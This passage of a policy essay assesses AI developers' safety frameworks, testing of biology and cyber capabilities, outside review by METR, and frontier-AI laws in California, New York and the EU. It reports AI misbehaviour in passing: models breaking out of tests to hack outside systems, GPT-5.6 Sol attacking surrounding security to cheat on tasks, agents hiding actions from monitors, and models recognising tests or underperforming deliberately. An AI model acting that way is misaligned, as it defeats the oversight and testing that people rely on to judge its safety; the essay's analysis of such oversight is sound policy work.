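### Lapses and shorter tests

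A company with good safety habits follows its own procedures even when nobody is forcing it to. The record on this is uneven. Anthropic missed a testing deadline and withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 tests. Axios reported that in 2026 Anthropic also gave models internet access in a phase of testing where they should have had none. A Meta model hacked an outside organization's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test. A developer that hires others to run its tests still has to check that they contain the model.

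OpenAI's main failure in the Hugging Face case was in the design of its procedures. Before the break-in, it concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor some runs with tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products were off during the incident, as part of the testing procedure. Testing without safeguards makes sense because they can hide what a model can do, but a framework that requires more testing then also requires developers to run dangerous models without their usual protections. Doing so is safe only if the company's habit of containment is as strong as its habit of testing.

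Testing time has also shrunk. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". His argument is reasonable for tests that a program can run and score, but automation speeds up expert studies and laboratory work much less. A capability threshold does not by itself determine how long testing should take, so a developer can shorten its tests without breaking its framework.

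Publication is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can see whether a report has appeared. That same month, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release, as it had for six earlier systems, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But OpenAI decides which of its releases count as frontier.

### Evidence from the companies themselves

Most of what the public knows about these habits comes from the companies. Outsiders can confirm when a model came out or that a classifier blocks certain requests, but they cannot easily find out which training runs stopped, who persuaded whom, or what managers would have done without the framework. OpenAI said that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays", but the only figure it gave for judging this was an estimate of the computing power used for monitoring. A company's own account can establish that its staff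 followed a procedure and can plausibly explain how the framework led them to do so, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have acted differently without the framework.

Karnofsky's account is more credible than most because he admits to confusion and doubtful results. But he was defending a policy rewrite he had led, and both his success story and his warning support its move to achievable goals. His account may well be accurate, but it would be more convincing if staff who had no part in designing the policy confirmed it.

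Outside reviewers can find problems that an honest company would not know to report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review in 2026. Reuters reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

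## Whether frameworks built lasting capacity to test for dangerous capabilities

A framework's safeguards take effect only after someone concludes that a model has reached a threshold. That conclusion requires people who can run the tests, methods that separate dangerous models from harmless ones, access to the models, and a way to reach verdicts that outsiders will accept. This capacity is lasting if it keeps working as models improve and companies change their policies. According to the Measurement premise, frameworks help build this capacity.

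### Who does the testing

In 2023, METR warned that the science of testing AI for catastrophic risks was "very new", and METR could not promise tests that would catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Few organizations did this work then, but the field has since grown. The leading developers have their own testing teams, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, tests models' biology capabilities before release, most recently those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, all the frontier developers have cited its tests in documents for major releases.

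Governments also began testing. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which it turned into a testing institute that November. The United States set up a counterpart inside its standards agency. In 2025 the two governments renamed their institutes the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The teams doing this work can be small. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, has eleven contributors. The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance in biology took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, more than one leading set of biology test questions and less than another. A member of the trial team concluded in a METR post (METR, 2026) that skilled people, especially good organizers, were harder to find than money. Some of the people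 now running tests might otherwise have done other safety research.

Frameworks did not create most of these organizations. METR was already testing models when it helped develop the idea of frameworks. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first framework, several companies promised the White House that they would test whether their models could copy themselves. The British and American governments set up their own institutes, and charities have paid for some of the other work.

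Frameworks gave testers more to do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against its interests. Anthropic did this as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose. It shared unredacted drafts with METR, which published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day as the report. This is unusually direct evidence of a framework's effect, because Anthropic gave the policy as its reason at the time.

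Other developers' frameworks did not create the same demand for every kind of test. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covered seven developers and listed a controlled trial of how much a model helps people for only one, Anthropic. The other six included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all had frameworks by then.

### How biology entered the zone of ambiguity

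Most quick biology tests are benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can grade. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Benchmarks worked well while models were failing them, because a model that cannot work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through the procedure. That reassurance ended in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report put Claude Opus 4.6 at 48% on a virology knowledge test on which human experts averaged 22%.

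Passing a test for dangerous capabilities is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than failing is that it is safe. In an invented example, one in five new models could really help a beginner make a weapon. Nearly all of these would pass a quick test, but so would half of the harmless ones. A model that fails would then have less than a 1% chance of being dangerous, while one that passes would have about a one-in-three chance. Once every new model passes, developers learn nothing from the test, and their estimate stays at one in five.

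Anthropic therefore needed tests closer to the real danger. In one trial, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those without it, a 2.5-fold improvement. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8-fold, or a score of 70%. But the 63% score had a margin of 13 points either way, so it was consistent with scores both above and below the threshold.

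The other evidence was mixed too. Every participant made errors that counted as critical failures. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made mistakes that would stop many people from succeeding. Anthropic's later models scored above the ASL-3 threshold on longer virology tasks that they had to complete from start to finish. Anthropic later explained that it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education.

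Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. It now runs such expensive trials only when it has to decide whether a weaker model needs ASL-2 or ASL-3 safeguards, and it automatically applies the stricter safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4. This is a sensible way to save money, but it means that the trial evidence about Anthropic's strongest models comes from an older model. Anthropic is still significantly uncertain about the real risk. It doesn't know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagree about how much depends on practical know-how that people can't get from text. Testers also have to use safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

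### The trial with 153 novices

A laboratory trial can measure some of that practical know-how. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues on February 18, 2026, reports the largest such trial so far. Six days later, Anthropic wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" and that the results remained ambiguous.

This is probably the same trial, though neither document mentions the other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, funded the study with Sentinel Bio, a charity that works to prevent pandemics. Hong and colleagues also thank four Anthropic employees, along with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies.

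The team recruited people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

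The trial's main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives these success rates.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
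| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

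Some of the other measurements favored AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group, and the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. A very large effect is unlikely, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling, which might matter a great deal if many people tried to make weapons.

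The trial could also have underestimated the danger. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, though models can use photographs to diagnose problems. A determined attacker might also learn to use the models better. But participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and the team had simplified some of the tasks.

The result did help experts agree. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. After the Forecasting Research Institute told its forecasters the results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

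But the models in the trial were old by the time the results were published. The trial had ended almost six months earlier, on August 22, 2025, and METR counted four new frontier models released while it was running. METR proposed running such trials about twice a year, with quick tests in between. If each trial took eight months from first session to publication, as this one did, the latest published result would always concern models eight to fourteen months old.

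METR limited this proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model they run themselves. It also advised companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. A company can use such a trial to check whether a precaution was reasonable, but not to decide whether to release its newest model next week.

### Why cyber tests gave a clearer answer

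OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about Astra in much less time. Under its framework, a model is at the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data. So it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing much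 less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that had not yet been disclosed, so it could not have memorized them.

Experts then directed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack on the browser that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days after first raising the possibility.

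These tests were clearer mainly because OpenAI could let the model do the dangerous thing itself. An attack on a browser inside an isolated computer is a real attack, and testers can see whether it works. Biologists cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus, so they have to test harmless substitutes and argue about how well the results carry over. Their tests are also slow, because living cells take weeks to grow.

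The lower biology thresholds concern how much a model helps people, so testers need many participants and a comparison group, and the result depends partly on how well the participants use the model. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks instead concerns what a model can do without people. Cyber tests that are no longer useful are also easier to replace than biology tests, because researchers regularly disclose new software flaws.

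Even so, Astra's rating required judgment. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI was rating its own model. The tests were decisive because Astra succeeded. If it had failed, OpenAI would have had to determine whether the model lacked the ability or the testers had not given it the right tools and instructions.

The higher biology thresholds will probably be even harder to test than the lower ones. They concern expert teams and new weapons. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success at original research is harder to define.

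### Tests that models outgrow or recognize

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous AI research, meaning they scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish one model from another. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

METR is trying to stay ahead of AI models with harder tests. It rates tasks by how long they take people, and the length of tasks that leading models can complete has grown exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of these required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. People therefore still have to do much of the work of inventing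 tests, even as models outgrow the old ones more quickly.

Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. This evaluation awareness is most serious for tests of a model's intentions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and objected mainly that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

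The same problem complicates one of OpenAI's more encouraging results. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may have become much better at respecting limits, which would fit its results on OpenAI's other alignment tests. It may also have been better at recognizing the chance to cheat as a trap, and its behavior in this test alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

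Tests of ability have a related weakness, since a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly. But it cannot fake a working attack on a browser, so testers can trust a success more than a failure. A framework that relies on failures to show that a model is safe will become less reliable as models get better at recognizing tests.

### Outside review in 2026

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a survey that asked employees how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "<50%", so even if everyone chose it, the survey could not distinguish a negligible chance from a 40% chance.

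The survey had other problems. Its title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule out the threshold. When five employees did not choose the lowest answer at first, Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. The company then wrote that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

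METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but considered Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research during months of public use. Its sabotage review had also drawn some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Experience after release can be good evidence about a model, but it comes too late for a framework meant to determine whether the model is safe to release.

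The reviews are slow as well. METR began its review of the research section on March 6 and published it nine weeks later. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

METR's access to companies has improved unevenly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

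| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | Company control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February research section | The report, internal documents and answers to questions | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Pilot with four companies | Their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and private information | Could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the final report |
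| Review of Anthropic's August misalignment section | Only the internal version of the report | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Deeper access gave METR better evidence but left the public less able to check its reasoning. Anthropic said the November redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This concern is reasonable, since details of how a company accelerates its research may themselves be dangerous. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what Anthropic had removed. But readers had to take much of the argument on trust, and even the people who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

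METR also depends on companies' goodwill. In the four-company pilot, METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the risk. It acknowledged that its need for good relationships had influenced such decisions. A company that disliked the process could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and METR had agreed not to reveal such a withdrawal.

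METR, an outside reviewer, continued to review Anthropic even after the company gave up its promise to pause, and later gained more access. The rules on Risk Reports in Anthropic's new policy encouraged this.

Outside review is still incomplete. METR did not review the biology sections of the February report, which listed classifiers as a protection for Anthropic's stronger models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure in August that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A reviewer would have had to check where the classifiers were running to find this gap, because testing the model and the classifiers would not have revealed it.

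When Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August Risk Report. He urged it to request one for the next report, which is due by about February 2027. The Trust may not need to, because Anthropic has since said that it has met its AI research threshold, and its policy may therefore require the review.

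## From company frameworks to law

METR could examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's models only as far as the companies allowed, but legislators can make disclosure compulsory. In 2023, METR hoped that company frameworks would give legislators tested procedures to start from. A framework used this way would be a regulatory template, a practice that some companies already follow and that legislators can copy into rules for a whole industry.

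A law can copy three duties from a framework. A duty to publish requires a developer to write a framework and let outsiders read it. A duty to follow subjects the developer to a penalty for ignoring what it wrote. A duty to stop bars the developer from building or releasing a model while the necessary safeguards are missing.

If a developer has promised in its framework to halt at some threshold, a law that requires it to follow the framework also requires it to halt. But the developer can usually remove the promise, so it controls whether the law will ever stop it.

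### The rules in California, New York and Europe

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers, protection of model weights, and handling of risks from models they use internally.

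SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law itself doesn't require them to stop developing or deploying a model. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 13 minutes. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

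New York's legislature went further at first. In June 2025 it passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes by an AI acting on its own. The attorney general could seek $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, so a judge might have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

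Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, has no such prohibition. The law firm Cooley reported in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that New York had copied its new framework requirements from California. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. The final law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers details such as ownership and contact information, not safety. New York's regulator can write further rules, a power that California's law does not provide.

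The amendment also narrowed what developers must report. Under the original bill, they had to report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request, or if important controls failed, in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would fit fairly well. New York now uses California's definition, under which loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model subverting its developer's controls counts only if it uses deception, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in might not meet these conditions.

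The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still obey the AI Act but isn't bound by the code.

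Signatories must adopt a framework, notify the EU's AI Office of it, and publish a summary where necessary. They must set measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for things like weak testing or safeguards that fail. If it is not, they may not proceed with development, release or use until they have reduced the risk and reassessed it.

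The AI Act's duties for these developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is now €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For the company with $40 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.2 billion.

| Rules | Publish | Follow | Stop | Maximum penalty | In force |
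|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, original RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, before deployment | $10 million, then $30 million, plus court orders | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| EU code, for signatories | Summary, where necessary | Yes | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the AI Act | Enforceable under the Act from August 2, 2026 |

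### What legislators borrowed

California's legislature wrote into its law a finding that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. New York's legislature included nearly the same finding in its own law. Williams and Freund also describe company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in all three places. Anthropic says its own policy helped inform those rules. It has an interest in saying so, but the legislative findings make the general claim that company frameworks influenced the law credible.

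The European code has the same basic structure as a company framework, with capability tiers, tests, safeguards and a decision about whether to go ahead. It also has something like a marginal-risk clause, which exempts a model from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Governments and companies then borrowed from these rules. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York used it as one. Anthropic modeled its nonbinding public goals partly on the transparency laws it had been promoting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for developers, draws mainly on the European code. METR warned that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

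The Template premise is therefore right that frameworks became models for law, but the American laws mostly copied their weaker parts. Karnofsky attributes this to legislators finding it much easier to require what companies already do. The history of the two state laws fits this explanation fairly well. Large developers were already publishing frameworks, and the requirement to publish them survived. New York's deployment ban was dropped, and developers had little record of holding back dangerous models, though they had promised to do so.

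However, the lack of an established practice did not stop New York's legislature from passing the ban. The governor's objections or pressure from industry may better explain the ban's removal. European officials also went beyond what companies were doing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". These examples do not show whether legislators would have demanded more if companies had never published frameworks.

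### Who decides whether a developer must stop

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses under certain circumstances. He was right about the laws then in force in America. But his claim that governments had not come close is harder to defend, because New York's legislature had passed a ban on unreasonably risky deployments eight months earlier, and the governor had signed it, though only on the condition that it be changed.

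One commenter objected that the European code already required a pause, because signatories may proceed only if they determine the systemic risk is acceptable. The commenter also asked how that requirement differed from the kind of regulation that would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its own promise to pause.

The main difference is that the developer makes the first decision. It defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the result is acceptable. It may also express its estimates in words such as "moderate", so it can satisfy the code without giving the probability of harm that Siméon Campos asked for in 2023. A developer that wants to release a model has the same incentive to reach a favorable conclusion as under its own framework.

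But the developer has to defend its conclusion to a regulator. Before putting a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk, explains how it made the decision, and identifies foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If the AI Office is not satisfied, it can ask for access to the model and test it. It can also require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Neither of the two state laws gives a regulator comparable powers.

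OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with these laws, defines its highest tier for cyberattacks in essentially the same way as the Critical threshold that Astra reached. If OpenAI offered Astra in Europe, it could satisfy the code's rule on proceeding by judging its own safeguards sufficient, as it did in September. The rule would have required a longer delay only if the AI Office had disagreed with that judgment.

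The code would still require OpenAI to define a level of cyber capability beyond Critical, which its Preparedness Framework does not have. This is because the code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. A further tier would make OpenAI say in advance what it would regard as more dangerous, though it would not in itself make Astra safer. Critics of frameworks have complained about the lack of such advance definitions since 2023.

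Karnofsky's claim about safeguards is more accurate than his claim about pauses. None of the three sets of rules names a dangerous capability and prescribes an ambitious safeguard for it. The code lists particular security measures, but a developer may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. On pauses, he overlooked a European requirement that developers stop under certain conditions, though the Commission could not yet enforce it when he wrote. The requirement's effectiveness depends on whether the AI Office has the expertise to identify a bad risk assessment and the will to act on it.

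### Early enforcement and the federal challenge

The AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers for a year before it gained its enforcement powers. It still regards these talks as its "first tool of choice" and would use its formal powers where talking proves insufficient. This is a sensible way for a new regulator to learn, but fines and recalls may be rare as a result, even if many developers fall short. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes some independent sources of information, including a panel of 60 experts and a channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies. The AI Office would need such sources to challenge a developer's account of its own model.

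California's law has been in force longer, but it will be hard for the public to judge how well it works before 2027. Developers send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. State public-records law does not cover these summaries or the reports of individual incidents. From January 1, 2027, the office will publish annual reports with anonymized and combined information about incidents. New York's equivalent reports start a year later.

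The federal government may also override both state laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt such laws and replace them with federal rules. Cooley explained that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. OpenAI was still treating California's law as binding when it published its compliance document at the end of May.

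SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted the state laws without imposing similar duties, American developers' remaining legal duties to have a framework would come mainly from Europe. The Template premise would then depend heavily on a voluntary code that Meta has not signed.

### Ambitious promises as legal risks

A law that makes a company follow its own framework can discourage the company from writing an ambitious one. Suppose one company promises to monitor 99% of its AI agents' work, another promises "appropriate" monitoring, and both monitor 95%. The first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second probably has not, although the two are equally safe. The first company would therefore have good reason to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

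The problem is worst where the law sets no minimum standard. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject but does not specify how strong the safeguards must be, so modest promises can satisfy it. The European code reduces the problem by requiring a state-of-the-art framework and a justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, so a vague promise could itself fall short.

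Developers can also avoid a penalty by revising a promise before they break it. Under SB 53, a company can materially change its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes weakening a framework more visible, and perhaps more embarrassing, but it enforces each version only while it is in effect.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic was already using its *Frontier Compliance Framework* when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. It designed the document to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of the new laws and identifies it as the framework California requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law.

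OpenAI's compliance document is cautious in ways that legal risk could explain. It has no counterpart to the Preparedness Framework's halt rule for models at the Critical level. It commits OpenAI to withholding a model from deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, which leaves the company more room for judgment. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, it could therefore argue that it had not violated the framework it adopted under California law. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek outside expertise, and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

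That argument might not succeed. California defines a framework by its function, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits this definition whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also states that the two documents together describe its practices. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that sincerely promised to halt and later changed its mind would probably not violate that rule.

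OpenAI may also have an innocent reason for keeping two documents. The laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, apply only above certain amounts of computing power, and require information that a company's technical staff may not need. European law also applies to OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, whose board has its own oversight role. Putting the legal material in a separate document is convenient and leaves the company free to revise its internal policy as the science changes. When OpenAI (2026) announced the compliance document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

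The compliance document is also broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation and includes tiers for a model's ability to deceive people, avoid detection and act without authorization. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has no developed tiers for it. Even so, legal requirements appear to have made the company address in writing some dangers that its voluntary policy left out.

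Legal risk is a poor explanation for the most important retreat by either company. Karnofsky began pushing Anthropic to give up its promise to pause about seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and for reasons that had little to do with state penalties. The compliance documents are better evidence about what happens next. If legal risk is shaping them, the companies are likely to keep their most demanding promises out of them, because regulators can enforce what they contain, even after those promises have become routine and easy to keep. If the innocent explanation is right, OpenAI would have little reason to leave its halt rule out of the next version.

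## How earlier voluntary industry codes fared

Incrementalists expect voluntary frameworks to become stricter and eventually turn into enforceable law. Other industries adopted voluntary codes with the same expectation decades ago, and some of those codes are now old enough to assess. The closest comparisons are codes that their sponsors meant to tighten, either by promising continual improvement or by setting targets in stages. One-off pledges and fixed technical standards are less comparable because nobody expected them to improve.

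Four codes fit this description: Responsible Care in the American chemical industry, the European carmakers' 1998 agreement on carbon dioxide, the peer inspections run by American nuclear operators, and the European Union's code on disinformation. The nuclear case fits loosely, since its inspectors judge plants against "excellence" rather than a schedule of rising targets. The four codes share a design, but their results differ a good deal.

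These cases are still not a random sample. Nash examined the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes emerged in industries that the public and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. Those industries had more problems to fix than most and more reason to fear legislation. Researchers also tend to study codes that left good data, so codes that their members quietly abandoned may never have been studied. The cases can suggest what helps a code become stricter, but they cannot show how likely a code is to do so.

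### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

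The codes specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the code, but had never done so.

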